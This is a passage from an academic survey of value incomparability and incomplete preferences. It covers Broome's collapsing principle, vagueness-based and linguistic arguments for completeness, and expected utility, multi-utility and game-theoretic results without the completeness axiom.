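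The collapsing principle also produces a sharp edge in Broome's own account. As the salary falls, "the secure career is better" stops being true and becomes indeterminate at an exact point. Broome admits that this is paradoxical, but prefers his account as "the lesser of two evils" because a drop from true to indeterminate is less abrupt than a drop from true to false. Even if he is right, the collapsing principle produces the sharp edges in both accounts, so they could equally be a reason to doubt the principle.

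Broome argues for it with an example. Canberra names its suburbs after great Australians. Suppose it is false that Wye is a greater Australian than Exe, but not false that Exe is greater than Wye. The next suburb should plainly be named after Exe, and Broome thinks this could not be plain unless Exe were the greater Australian. But an option can be the obvious choice even if it is not true that it is better. If we know that one box holds at least as much money as another, and perhaps more, we should plainly take the first box, even though the amounts may be equal.

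### Clocks, holidays and a balding cavalier

Erik Carlson (2003) shows in *John Broomes argument mot ojämförbara värden* ("John Broome's argument against incomparable values") that the principle is equivalent to the claim that if it is indeterminate whether x is better than y, it is also indeterminate whether y is better than x. This symmetry claim is easier to test than the original principle.

Carlson's counterexample is a pair of alarm clocks that differ only in that one is waterproof. It may be indeterminate whether being waterproof makes an alarm clock better, since alarm clocks seldom get wet, but it certainly doesn't make the clock worse. So it may be indeterminate whether the waterproof clock is better, but it is false that the other clock is better.

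Broome replied that it can't be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to something's value. *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (Gustafsson 2018) avoids this reply with an example of two prospective cavaliers. Baldness definitely counts against a cavalier, for superficial reasons. One man is definitely not bald, the other is borderline bald, and they are otherwise alike. The borderline bald man is definitely not the better cavalier, but it is indeterminate whether he is worse.

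Elson, who criticized Chang's chaining argument, tried to show that the collapsing principle leads to contradiction. He prefers to take his holidays in large countries but does not otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is not false that France is better than Ireland, so by the principle France is better. Only being large could make it better, so France must be large. But the same reasoning shows that China is better than France, so France must not be large.

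Gustafsson answers that the contradiction depends on an extra assumption, that one country is better than another only if the first is large and the second is not. One could instead say that a borderline large country is better than one that is definitely not large. Gustafsson concludes that the principle is consistent with borderline cases but implausible, because it gives the wrong result about the cavaliers. Broome has since accepted Elson's case as a counterexample, though he still thinks the principle may hold for more ordinary comparatives.

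*A more plausible collapsing principle* (Andersson and Herlitz 2018) weakens the conclusion. Whenever "y is F-er than x" is false and "x is F-er than y" is not, it follows only that x is F-er than y *or equally F*. This fits all three cases. The waterproof clock, for example, is either better than the other clock or exactly as good.

Even the weaker principle rules out gaps with vague edges. Suppose that the secure career is a borderline case at both $71,000 and $72,000. By the weaker principle, the secure career at $71,000 is at least as good as the adventurous career. The secure career is better at $72,000 than at $71,000, so at $72,000 it is definitely better than the adventurous career. This contradicts the supposition that $72,000 is a borderline case.

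Andersson and Herlitz think the weaker principle is at least as intuitive as the original. But the cases that make it look right compare things that differ in only one respect. The clocks are like this, so if the waterproof clock isn't better, the two must be equal. When two careers are at the edge of a gap, a secure career that isn't better may be neither better nor equal, so someone who believes in gaps has no reason to accept that it must be at least as good.

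Another of Carlson's examples counts against both versions. It uses a theory on which a pleasure's value depends on its intensity and duration. One pleasure is better than another if it is greater in one respect and no less in the other. If one is more intense and the other lasts longer, it is indeterminate whether the more intense one is better, but false that the longer one is.

The weaker principle implies that the more intense pleasure is at least as good as the longer one. If the more intense pleasure then lasted slightly longer, but was still shorter than the other, it would be definitely better, which the theory denies. Carlson does not find this theory plausible, but he sees no conceptual mistake in it, and a principle of logic should not rule out a theory without one.

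There is also a positive reason to think that gaps can have vague boundaries. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), Rabinowicz doubts that vagueness rules out gaps, and he adds vagueness to a formal model of value that allows both. On his account, one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, which suggests how gaps and vagueness could coexist.

Suppose that reason definitely permits people to require anywhere from $50,000 to $70,000 before they prefer the secure career, and that it is vague whether it also permits them to require $75,000. Then there is a definite gap at $60,000. At $72,000, it is false that the adventurous career is better, since reason clearly permits preferring the secure one, but it is indeterminate whether the secure career is better. This violates both versions of the collapsing principle, yet it seems coherent. So Broome's argument does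 not show that real gaps are impossible.

### Vagueness as the simpler explanation

Vagueness might still be the best explanation of the hard cases, even if it is not the only possible one. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of their puzzling features without the collapsing principle. Nearly everyone already accepts that "better" is vague, so if vagueness is enough to explain the cases, people who believe in a further phenomenon need to give evidence for it.

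Vague weights explain why a slight improvement to one career does not settle which is better but a large enough improvement does, because the improved career is then better at every acceptable weight. They also explain why someone who cannot rank two careers can often say exactly how each is better than the other.

This seems to be a stronger argument than Broome's, but it has limits. It explains *most* features, not all, and Chang thinks one it leaves unexplained is that people argue about hard comparisons when they would not argue about whether a borderline man is bald. The explanation also supports completeness only if every acceptable precise meaning of "better" is a complete ranking. If some are partial rankings, the explanation allows gaps again. The cases of taste and pain in the previous section are also harder to treat as vagueness about weights, because someone who compares coffee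 with tea may not be weighing anything.

### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. On their view, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but we cannot find out what it is. If the same is true of "better career", one exact weight is correct, perhaps 0.5137, and every pair of careers has a ranking.

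This ignorance differs from the kind that Chang's hiring committee might hope to remedy by reading more. Epistemicists usually hold that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, and that slightly different use would have put the boundary somewhere else. We can't track such small differences in use, so no amount of research into careers will reveal the boundary.

Epistemicists can also reply to the case of coffee and tea, where the drinker's own judgment seemed to settle which tastes better to them. The reply is that this judgment settles the clear cases, and that in close cases there is a boundary the drinker cannot locate. But then there would be a fact about which drink tastes better *to someone* that this person could never detect. Broome rejects undetectable boundaries even for "redder than", and they seem harder to accept for taste.

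An epistemicist can't use Broome's argument against gaps, though. Broome objects to gaps because they would have sharp edges, but if epistemicism is right, every vague word has sharp edges. To defend completeness, an epistemicist has to show that the sharp, hidden boundaries of "better" leave no gap between them. Flanigan and Halstead tried to do this in 2018 with a principle that links "better" to "good", and a similar link is central to the most ambitious defence of completeness from language.

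### The logic of comparatives

In *The case for comparability*, Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl (2022) argue that completeness is part of the logic of comparative expressions in general, including "healthier", "funnier" and "danced as beautifully as". Their principle, which they call Comparability, is that if two things are each at least as F as themselves, then one is at least as F as the other.

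The condition excludes things to which the word does not apply. The square root of two is not at least as tall as itself, so the principle does not imply that it can be compared in height with the Eiffel Tower. The word must also keep the same sense throughout. A seminar and Fifth Avenue are both long, but the seminar is long in time and the avenue is long in space.

The argument takes some other principles for granted, which most believers in gaps accept:

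- Transitivity: if x is at least as F as y, and y is at least as F as z, then x is at least as F as z.
- Strict Comparison: x is more F than y if and only if x is at least as F as y and y is not at least as F as x.
- Monotonicity: if x is F, and y is at least as F as x, then y is F.

People rely on these principles whatever the subject, which is evidence that they are principles of logic. In an example from the philosopher Samuel Wheeler, someone invents the word "glof" and tells us that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred. We can infer that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

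Dorr and colleagues think that Comparability has the same kind of support. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. If Alex had no more fun than Sam, it seems to follow that Sam had at least as much fun as Alex. If there were a gap between the two papers, the first inference would have a true premise and a false conclusion. People accept that inference even though papers can be good in many different ways, which is when we would expect gaps.

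Someone who believes in gaps might answer that "isn't as good as" merely *suggests* "is worse than". But other relations that leave some pairs unranked carry no such suggestion. Nobody who is told that my carburettor is not part of your computer infers that your computer is part of my carburettor.

People can say "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A minus" without sounding presumptuous, even when nobody knows whether the papers can be ranked. This is evidence against the view that people who use "as good as" take for granted that the two things can be ranked.

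These are good replies, but the inference is less secure than it first appears. Dorr and colleagues acknowledge in a note that it is less compelling when "isn't" is replaced with a more explicit negation, such as "it is not the case that". They suggest that we may hear the longer phrase as refusing to assert something rather than denying it. They may be right, but the explicit version matters most for completeness, which concerns what follows when "at least as good" is simply false. And if negation can carry extra meaning in the long version, it may do so in the short one too.

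Some comparisons do seem to violate Comparability. Suppose that *The Lord of the Rings* is more entertaining than Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, but that Parfit's book is the more edifying of the two. Then neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. "Better" does not seem to combine comparisons in this way. If "better career" just meant "more interesting and more secure", a career that was more secure than another and equally interesting would not be better, but it clearly is. The phrase "more edifying and entertaining" violates Strict Comparison in the same way, so Dorr and his co-authors do not count it as a genuine comparative.

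### Good careers and careers that are not good

Their other main argument starts from inferences such as "Kara is healthy, and Sam is not healthy, so Kara is healthier than Sam." The general principle, which they call Strong Monotonicity, is that if x is F and y is not F, then x is more F than y. The principle does not refer to ties or gaps, and it seems obvious that, for example, a good career is better than one that isn't good.

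It nevertheless causes trouble for gaps. Take a series of clarinettist careers that differ only in salary, in steps of $10. Some of the careers are good and some are not, so at some step a career x that is not good is followed by a career x⁺ that is. If the small-improvement argument works anywhere, there should be a legal career y that is in a gap with both. But y is either good or not good:

1. If y is good, it is better than x, which is not.
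2. If y is not good, x⁺ is better than y.

Either way, y is not in a gap with both. This reasoning does not require anyone to know where "good" begins. It requires only that every career is either good or not good, which Dorr and colleagues assume even for borderline cases. (Philosophers who reject that assumption for vague words have a reason to reject Comparability too.)

So gaps cannot extend across the boundary between good careers and the rest. A defender of gaps could accept this one exception, but it would be strange, because clarinettist careers near the boundary, like those elsewhere in the series, are better than many legal careers in some ways and worse in others. The exception would also mean that the judgments behind the small-improvement argument are sometimes wrong without our noticing any difference.

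The same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", so there would have to be more exceptions. We can also change what counts as "very good" from one conversation to another. If incomparable things can't fall on opposite sides of that line wherever we might draw it, there are no small-improvement cases.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of gaps in value. Gustafsson (2020) had already rejected Strong Monotonicity for "good", on the grounds that it conflicts with incomparability when combined with further assumptions about value.

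Strong Monotonicity fails on some standards of goodness. Suppose one career is better than another exactly when it has a higher total at every weight on interest from 0.4 to 0.6, and a career is good exactly when it is better than an ordinary one, which scores 4.5 on both dimensions. Career C scores 5 on both, so its total is always 5 and it is good. Career A scores 10 for interest and 0 for security. Its total is 4 when the weight is 0.4, so it isn't better than the ordinary career and isn't good. But C is not better than A, because A's total is 6 when the weight is 0.6.

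This is consistent, so Strong Monotonicity does not follow from transitivity or from the idea that good things are those that exceed some standard. But accepting this requires us to say "C is a good career and A is not, but C is no better than A", which sounds wrong.

A defender might explain this by pointing out that "not good" usually suggests "rather bad", as "not happy" suggests "rather unhappy". A merely fails to beat the ordinary career at every weight, which does not make it bad. Dorr and colleagues reply that the inference still works when we cancel the suggestion. If Cassidy is happy and Riley is neither happy nor unhappy, it still seems to follow that Cassidy is happier than Riley. The inference works equally well for "sad", even though "not sad" does not suggest "rather happy".

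This is probably their best argument. Someone who believes in gaps can reject Strong Monotonicity without contradiction, but has to treat a very natural inference as unreliable. How serious this is depends on how often the inference would fail. In the example, it fails only when the good career is not far above the standard, and everyday comparisons between healthy and unhealthy people are rarely that close. But people seem to accept the inference without checking how far apart the two things are.

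### Explaining away the hard cases

If Comparability is a principle of logic, something must be wrong with the judgments about careers. Dorr and colleagues compare these judgments to the remark that George Costanza is not bald, but is not *not* bald either. We don't hear this as a contradiction, because we take the speaker to mean that Costanza is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Similarly, someone who says that neither of two comedians is funnier, and that they are not equally funny, may mean only that none of the three relations definitely holds.

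They find support for this in the way philosophers phrase their examples. Parfit wrote that there were "no precise truths" about which of two ordeals was worse, and Chang supposes that we "rationally judge" that neither career is better. Philosophers who reject transitivity, by contrast, say flatly that B is worse than A. This is weak evidence, since philosophers often hedge when nothing is vague.

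Chang's main objection to explanations of this kind was that we can settle a borderline case arbitrarily, but not a hard comparison. Dorr and his co-authors answer with a long series of careers that runs from poor to excellent and alternates between two kinds. Each career seems neither better nor worse than the next. At every step, it also seems wrong to say that the next career is good and the present one is not. But if that is wrong at every step, the excellent career at the end is good only if the poor one at the start is good too.

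The mistake at some step must come from the vagueness of "good", yet these judgments feel just like the comparative ones. We also can't pick an arbitrary step at which careers become good while we're still puzzled about how the two careers at that step compare. Vagueness can therefore produce the experience that Chang describes, so the experience isn't good evidence of a gap, though vagueness may not be responsible every time.

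They also think that the small-improvement argument proves too much. The chair of a hiring committee might say that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be silly to object that one candidate's CV would have been better if that candidate had taught one more class. Even Raz described the person in his example as equally suited to both careers.

One explanation is that we first compare the CVs by a coarse standard, on which they tie, and then switch to a finer one when someone mentions the extra class. If we do the same with the careers, each judgment is true by the standard in use when we make it, but no single standard makes all of them true. This explanation works well for casual remarks about CVs but is less convincing for Chang's committee, which spent weeks on fine distinctions.

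### From words to values and preferences

Suppose Comparability is part of the logic of "better". In earlier work from 2021, Dorr and colleagues used the principle to argue that everyone has complete preferences, and that there is almost always a unique thing we ought to do. These are surprising conclusions to draw from how "more" and "as" behave, and it is reasonable to ask how facts about words could establish them.

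The question of whether one of two careers must be better unless they are equally good is asked in English, so its answer depends partly on what "better" means. A philosopher who answers "no" while using "better" in a technical sense has changed the subject. Dorr and his co-authors make this point in reply to Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz, who suggested that a relation with gaps could usefully replace "better" even if it did not match the ordinary meaning, and who hoped to use it to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Dorr and his co-authors answer that this would avoid only a different conclusion, stated in the technical sense, and that the original problem would remain.

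But some relations leave pairs unranked, whatever words we use for them. For example, one outcome is Pareto-better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and this relation leaves many pairs unranked. Broome doubts that "Pareto-better" is the comparative of any adjective, since there seems to be no property of being "Pareto-good". He may be right, but that does not affect whether we should base our choices on the relation.

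The same holds for Rabinowicz's relation. If it is rationally permissible to prefer either career, and still is after a small raise in one of them, the chooser faces the same situation even if "better" doesn't mean "rationally required to be preferred". We can use the logic of "better" to work out which relation the word refers to, but not to decide which relation should guide choice.

For preferences, the argument from language is weaker still. "Wants x at least as much as y" may be a comparative that obeys Comparability, but completeness in decision theory concerns whatever relation the theorist has defined. Under Cailloux and Destercke's definition, for example, only lasting attractions count as preferences. A person might have no lasting attraction either way and still waver after one option improves, and facts about the word "wants" can't rule that out.

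Vagueness can also leave a chooser without a ranking to act on, even if completeness holds. It may be true that one of two careers is better or that they are equal, but indeterminate which. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Classifying comparability problems in a way that matters*, think the dispute over whether vagueness or a further relation such as parity explains these cases has reached an impasse, and they propose a new way of classifying the cases instead. The impasse matters less for decision theory than for the theory of value, because a chooser without a determinate ranking faces much the same problem on either explanation.

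## Mathematical results without completeness

A person whose ranking of outcomes has gaps must still make choices under risk, whatever explains the gaps. Several mathematicians and economists have worked out what remains of expected utility theory without completeness. A single utility function can still be consistent with the person's preferences, but describing them fully takes a set of functions.

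### One function that respects the preferences

Aumann proved the earliest theorem of this kind in his 1962 paper. Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes, and that a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy transitivity and independence. Aumann added a weak form of continuity: if the person prefers every mixture of p and q to r, however small the chance of p, then they do not prefer r to q. Write E_p[u] for the expected value of u in lottery p. Aumann showed that there is then a function u such that:

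- if p ≻ q, then E_p[u] > E_q[u];
- if p ∼ q, then E_p[u] = E_q[u].

Both conditions run in one direction only. A higher expected value does not imply a preference.

To see what this leaves out, return to careers A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and A⁺ (11, 1), and to weights on interest between 0.4 and 0.6. This time the range has nothing to do with the meaning of "better". It describes what one person wants. They prefer one career to another when its total is at least as high at every weight in the range and higher at some. (Assume also that they judge lotteries by expected scores.)

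Weights of 0.5 and 0.42 each give a function that satisfies Aumann's two conditions. The first function ranks A⁺ above B (6 to 5) and the second ranks it below B (5.2 to 5.8), but the person has neither preference. If we knew only one of the functions, we couldn't tell which parts of its ranking matched the person's preferences.

Such a function can still be used to find an undominated option. If an option maximizes u over the available options, the person prefers no available option to it, since any option they preferred would have a higher expected value. But maximizing u may miss other undominated options, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) point out in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by sets of scalar-valued functions*. With a weight of 0.5, we would find A⁺ and overlook B.

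The theorem does not extend to every infinite set of outcomes. Aumann found a counterexample with uncountably many dimensions, and Yakar Kannai found one with countably many in 1963. (Aumann also had to correct another theorem from the same paper in 1964.)

### A set of functions that describes them

In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a theorem that recovers the preferences completely. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, restate it and extend it. The outcomes may form any finite set, or an infinite one that mathematicians call a compact metric space, such as all sums of money from zero to a million dollars. The axioms are:

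- Reflexivity (p ≽ p for every lottery p) and transitivity.
- Independence, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but stated for ≽.
- Closedness: if lotteries p₁, p₂, … approach p, lotteries q₁, q₂, … approach q, and pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, then p ≽ q.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that p ≽ q if and only if every function in U gives p at least as high an expected value as q.

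In this multi-utility representation, the person prefers p to q when every function in U gives p at least as high an expected value and some function gives it a higher one. If one function gives p a higher expected value and another gives q a higher one, there is a gap in the ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had expected a result of this kind, with a list of utilities in place of a single number, but did not develop it.

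In the careers example, two functions are enough, one for each end of the range of weights. A career's total changes linearly with the weight, so a career that is ahead at both ends is ahead everywhere in between.

| Option | Scores | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 4 | 6 |
| A⁺ | (11, 1) | 5 | 7 |
| B | (0, 10) | 6 | 4 |
| A with far more interesting work | (15, 0) | 6 | 9 |
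| D, a middling career | (4.8, 4.8) | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| A coin toss between A and B | (5, 5) on average | 5 | 5 |

A⁺ beats A in both columns, so the person prefers it. B beats both A and A⁺ in one column and loses to both in the other, so there are two gaps in the ranking. The gap between A and B closes once A's interest score reaches 15, but it would never close under the severe rule from the first careers example.

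The idea behind the proof is geometric. By independence, whether p ≽ q holds depends only on the difference between the two lotteries, so we can represent the preference by the vector of numbers p(z) − q(z), one for each outcome z. If we add two such vectors or multiply one by a positive number, the result also represents a preference, so the vectors form a convex cone.

Closedness means that the cone includes its boundary, and a closed convex cone is always an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space corresponds to a utility function u, because it contains exactly the arrows p − q for which the sum of u(z)(p(z) − q(z)) is at least zero, which means E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u]. If the preferences are complete, the cone includes at least one of every pair of opposite arrows, so one function is enough.

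Different sets of functions can describe the same preferences. Adding the function for a weight of 0.5 to the two in the table doesn't change the preferences, because whenever those two rank a pair the same way, it does too. In general, two sets describe the same preferences if they generate the same functions using weighted sums with non-negative weights, added constants and limits. So we can't infer how many values a person has from the number of functions in U.

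The theorem proves that gaps in preferences are consistent with transitivity and independence, even under risk, and that we can calculate with them. It is not evidence that anyone has gaps, because people with complete preferences also satisfy the axioms, with a set containing just one utility function. It shows that gaps are rational only if we already think that rationality requires nothing beyond these axioms.

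It also leaves open what explains a gap. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, mentions a person who is unsure of their future tastes, a shopper who weighs price against safety, and a group that ranks policies only when all its members agree. The vague weights of the previous section would fit equally well, except that the set U has an exact boundary, so the gap between A and B closes at 15 and not at 14.99. Broome would probably find such an exact boundary as hard to believe here as he does for "better".

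With infinitely many outcomes, the result depends on which form of continuity is assumed. Leonetti considers lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes. For these, the representation exists whenever the whole set of outcomes is countable, but can fail to exist when the set is uncountable. McCarthy and colleagues show that the representation still exists in many uncountable cases if differences in value do not come in too many orders of magnitude.

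### An undominated option that no function selects

Career D in the table has an odd status. There is a gap between D and A and another between D and B, so D is undominated if the three careers are the only options. Yet no weight makes D the best of the three. Its total is always 4.8, and at every weight either A or B has a total of at least 5. The person also prefers a coin toss between A and B to D, although they prefer neither A nor B to D. (This result of independence conflicts with a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance.)

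Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that maximizing one function at a time finds all the undominated options if every function in U respects strict preferences, U is compact and convex, and every mixture of available lotteries is also available. In the example, every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 respects strict preferences except the two endpoints. At 0.4, (15, 0) has the same total as B, although the person prefers (15, 0).

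If the person can toss a coin between A and B, D becomes dominated. If they can't, we have to decide whether D is a reasonable choice. Evren's method excludes it, but comparing the careers two at a time does not. The multi-utility theorem doesn't settle this, because it describes preferences and doesn't give a rule for choosing.

Finding the undominated options can also be hard. Even with finitely many prizes, U may have to be infinite, for example when the cone of preferences is round rather than faceted. Evren compares the search to finding every Pareto-optimal policy for a society with infinitely many members.

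### Gaps in belief and gaps in taste

So far the probabilities have been known and the utilities have been unsettled. The economist Truman Bewley studied the reverse case in a 1986 paper, later published in 2002. His chooser has one utility function u but a set P of probability distributions over the possible states of the world. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, state his rule as follows, for any two options f and g whose outcomes depend on the state:

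f ≽ g if and only if the expected utility of f is at least that of g for every probability distribution in P.

Suppose someone cares only about income, which in each career depends on whether parliament passes a certain law. A is worth 10 if the law passes and 0 if it does not, B is worth 0 if it passes and 10 if it does not, and A⁺ is worth 11 if it passes and 1 if it does not. The person thinks the law's chance of passing is somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and can't be more precise. The expected utilities then equal the totals in the table, and there are again gaps between A and B and between A⁺ and B.

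But this person has no gap between any two outcomes. Once parliament has voted, they can rank the careers. They could also rank them if the incomes depended on a coin they knew to be fair, and A⁺ would then be better than B. Neither change would help the person torn between interest and security, who already knows how interesting and how secure each career is. Bewley's model therefore shows that someone can rank all outcomes and still have gaps between options, so it is no objection to completeness for outcomes.

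*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls these two conditions "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". A person can have both. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) describes such a person by a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function. The distribution from one pair can't always be combined with the utility function from another, because a person's doubts about what is likely may be linked to their doubts about what they want.

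Nau also warns that preferences alone do not fully separate belief from taste. Someone to whom every prize matters twice as much if it rains will bet exactly like someone who gives rain twice the odds. To infer probabilities from preferences, we have to assume that each prize is worth the same in every state, and no pattern of bets can confirm that assumption.

The same set of probabilities can also produce complete preferences if we replace "every" with "some" in Bewley's rule, so that f ≽ g whenever at least one distribution in P gives f an expected utility at least as high as g's. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied this rule in 2011 and called such preferences "justifiable". In the example, the person is now indifferent between A and B and between A⁺ and B, but still prefers A⁺ to A. Their preferences are complete but not transitive. Raleigh found the same choice between completeness and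 transitivity in the small-improvement argument. Here the incomplete preferences and the intransitive ones come from the same beliefs and utilities, so it would be strange to treat only one as a sign of confusion.

In *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, Duarte (2026) extends such representations to options whose consequences are quantum effects. Each member of the representing set combines a probability distribution with a quantum state.

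### Differences too small to notice

In 1956, two years before he published the small-improvement argument, Luce described a different source of unranked options. Someone who dislikes sweet coffee is given a row of several hundred cups, each with very slightly more sugar than the one before. They prefer the first cup to the last but can't taste the difference between any two neighbours. Luce called the resulting pattern of preference a semiorder. In 1958 Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that every semiorder on a finite set of options can be represented by a function u such that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y) + 1, where the 1 represents the threshold for noticing a difference.

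A semiorder has only one scale, which the person reads imprecisely, but it can produce the same pattern as a gap. Let u(x) = 0, u(y) = 0.6 and u(x⁺) = 1.2. The person prefers x⁺ to x because the difference of 1.2 is above the threshold, but does not rank y against either because those differences are only 0.6. Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist has exactly this pattern, so a single small improvement does not show whether the cause is a gap or a threshold.

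If a person does not prefer y to x, two improvements in a row to x are enough to guarantee that they prefer the result to y. Suppose they prefer x⁺⁺ to x⁺ and x⁺ to x. Each preference requires a difference in u of more than 1, so u(x⁺⁺) is greater than u(x) + 2. Since they do not prefer y to x, u(y) is at most u(x) + 1. Therefore u(x⁺⁺) is greater than u(y) + 1, and they must prefer x⁺⁺ to y.

In the careers example this doesn't happen. If A is improved to A⁺ and then to a career that scores (11.5, 1.5), with totals of 5.5 and 7.5, the person prefers each version to the one before. But B has totals of 6 and 4, so they still don't rank any of the three versions against B. An experimenter could look for the same pattern. If people always rank an option against y after its second noticeable improvement, a threshold explains their choices, and we don't need to suppose a gap.

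### When continuity forces completeness

Economists usually treat continuity as a technical condition. In a complete ranking, its common forms are equivalent, so it does not matter much which one they assume. Without completeness, two of these forms come apart:

- The closed condition: for all lotteries p, q and r, the set of probabilities α at which the mixture αp + (1 − α)q is at least as preferred as r includes its endpoints.
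- The open condition: if p ≻ q, then for any r there is a mixture of p and r, with some chance of each, that the person still prefers to q.

Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proves that nobody with gaps in their preferences can satisfy both the closed and the open condition, though both look harmless. The closed condition says that a preference that holds all the way up to a limit also holds at the limit. The open condition says that a preference survives a small enough risk of getting something else. The theorem concerns lotteries over finitely many prizes and preferences that are reflexive, transitive, independent and nontrivial, which means that the person prefers something to something else. If such preferences satisfy any two of the closed condition, the open condition and completeness, they satisfy the third.

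Dubra relies on a 1971 theorem by David Schmeidler that is not specific to lotteries, but there is also a short direct argument. Suppose that x ≻ y and that y and some z cannot be ranked. Consider lotteries that give z with probability ε and x otherwise.

1. When ε is 0, the lottery is just x, which the person prefers to y. When ε is 1, it is z, which is not at least as preferred as y.
2. By the closed condition, there is a largest ε at which the lottery is still at least as preferred as y. Call this lottery m.
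3. The person can't strictly prefer m to y. If they did, then by the open condition they would still prefer it after a slight increase in ε, and ε would not be the largest. So m ∼ y.
4. Since x ≻ y, independence implies that the person prefers m to the lottery that gives z with probability ε and y otherwise.
5. So they also prefer y to that lottery. The two differ only in the part with probability ε, where one gives y and the other gives z. By independence, y ≻ z, so there was no gap.

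It follows that if the person prefers some x to y, they can rank y against everything. They can then also rank any two lotteries p and q against each other. They prefer an even mixture of p and x to an even mixture of p and y, so they can rank the mixture of p and y against everything, including an even mixture of q and y. By independence, they can therefore rank p against q.

The severe rule and Lederman's variant of it each satisfy one condition and violate the other:

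| Rule | Closed condition | Open condition |
|---|---|---|
| Higher on both dimensions | Fails | Holds |
| At least as high on both, higher on one | Holds | Fails |

Suppose another career scores (10, 1). Under the severe rule, this career does not beat A, but any lottery between it and a career that scores (11, 1) does, however small the chance of (11, 1). Under Lederman's rule, the (10, 1) career beats A, but a lottery that adds any chance of getting B instead does not, because the expected score for interest falls below 10.

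McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, extend Dubra's theorem to infinitely many outcomes. They also examine the more usual form of the open condition, in which r must be worse than q. Together with the closed condition, this form does not quite force completeness. It allows a gap between two options only if no option is at least as preferred as both and none is at most as preferred as both. For example, someone might rank careers by interest if they are exactly equally secure and otherwise not rank them. This exception hardly helps people who believe in ordinary gaps, since anyone torn between law and music can easily imagine a career they would prefer to both.

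Giving up independence does not help much either. In *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018) derive completeness without it, from the two kinds of continuity and only part of transitivity. As *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018) observes, any theory of incomplete preferences in such a setting must weaken continuity, and most drop the open condition. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok did so in their multi-utility theorem. Bewley and Evren kept the open condition instead.

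McCarthy and Mikkola call their theorem an impossibility result. They think the two conditions are about equally plausible in the abstract, and that one possible response is to treat the theorem as a new argument for completeness. That argument would be weak because the conditions conflict only at the edge of a gap. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the gap between A and B ends when A's score for interest reaches 15. The closed condition requires (15, 0) to be at least as preferred as B, and the open condition requires that the person not strictly prefer it. In a complete ranking, the two options would be tied at that point, which would satisfy both conditions. A gap has no tie at its edge, so one condition must fail there. Someone with a gap can accept either answer at exactly 15 without changing their preferences on either side of it.

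### Games

Game theorists also usually give each player a single utility function. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would prefer a different choice, given what the others do. This definition still makes sense when players can't rank some pairs of outcomes, because it requires only that nobody prefer to switch.

In 1959 Lloyd Shapley studied two-person games in which each payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number. He showed that we can find the equilibria by turning each list into a weighted sum, with weights chosen separately for each player, and solving the resulting ordinary games. In 2005 Sophie Bade generalized this to games with incomplete preferences. The equilibria of such a game are all the equilibria of the games we get by filling in the gaps in the players' preferences in every admissible way. If the players' utility functions are concave,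 it is enough to fill in the gaps using weighted sums.

Suppose Row is choosing between careers A and B, which are in different cities, and Row's friend Column is choosing a city to live in. A and B are worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) to Row, wherever Column lives. Column gains 1 by living in the same city as Row.

| | Column picks A's city | Column picks B's city |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks A | Row (10, 0), Column 1 | Row (10, 0), Column 0 |
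| Row picks B | Row (0, 10), Column 0 | Row (0, 10), Column 1 |

Both matched outcomes are equilibria. Row does not prefer the other career in either case, and Column would lose 1 by moving. The unmatched outcomes are not equilibria, since Column would move.

If Row puts a fixed weight w on interest, A is worth 10w and B is worth 10(1 − w). When w is above 0.5, Row picks A, and the only equilibrium is the match in A's city. When w is below 0.5, the only equilibrium is the match in B's city. Both matches are equilibria only when w is exactly 0.5. An analyst who assigned Row almost any single utility function would therefore rule out an outcome that is consistent with everything Row wants.

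Even a weight of 0.5 does not reproduce the gap in Row's preferences. If A⁺ replaces A, and is worth 6 at that weight while B is worth 5, the match in B's city is no longer an equilibrium. Under Row's actual preferences, both matches are still equilibria.

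## Choosing once: options with no best among them

The usual rule for choosing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is optimization, which means choosing an option that is at least as good as every other. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker rule, maximization, which means choosing an undominated option. An option is undominated if you don't prefer any other available option to it. This standard for one person choosing alone is about as modest as that of an equilibrium, in which nobody prefers to switch.

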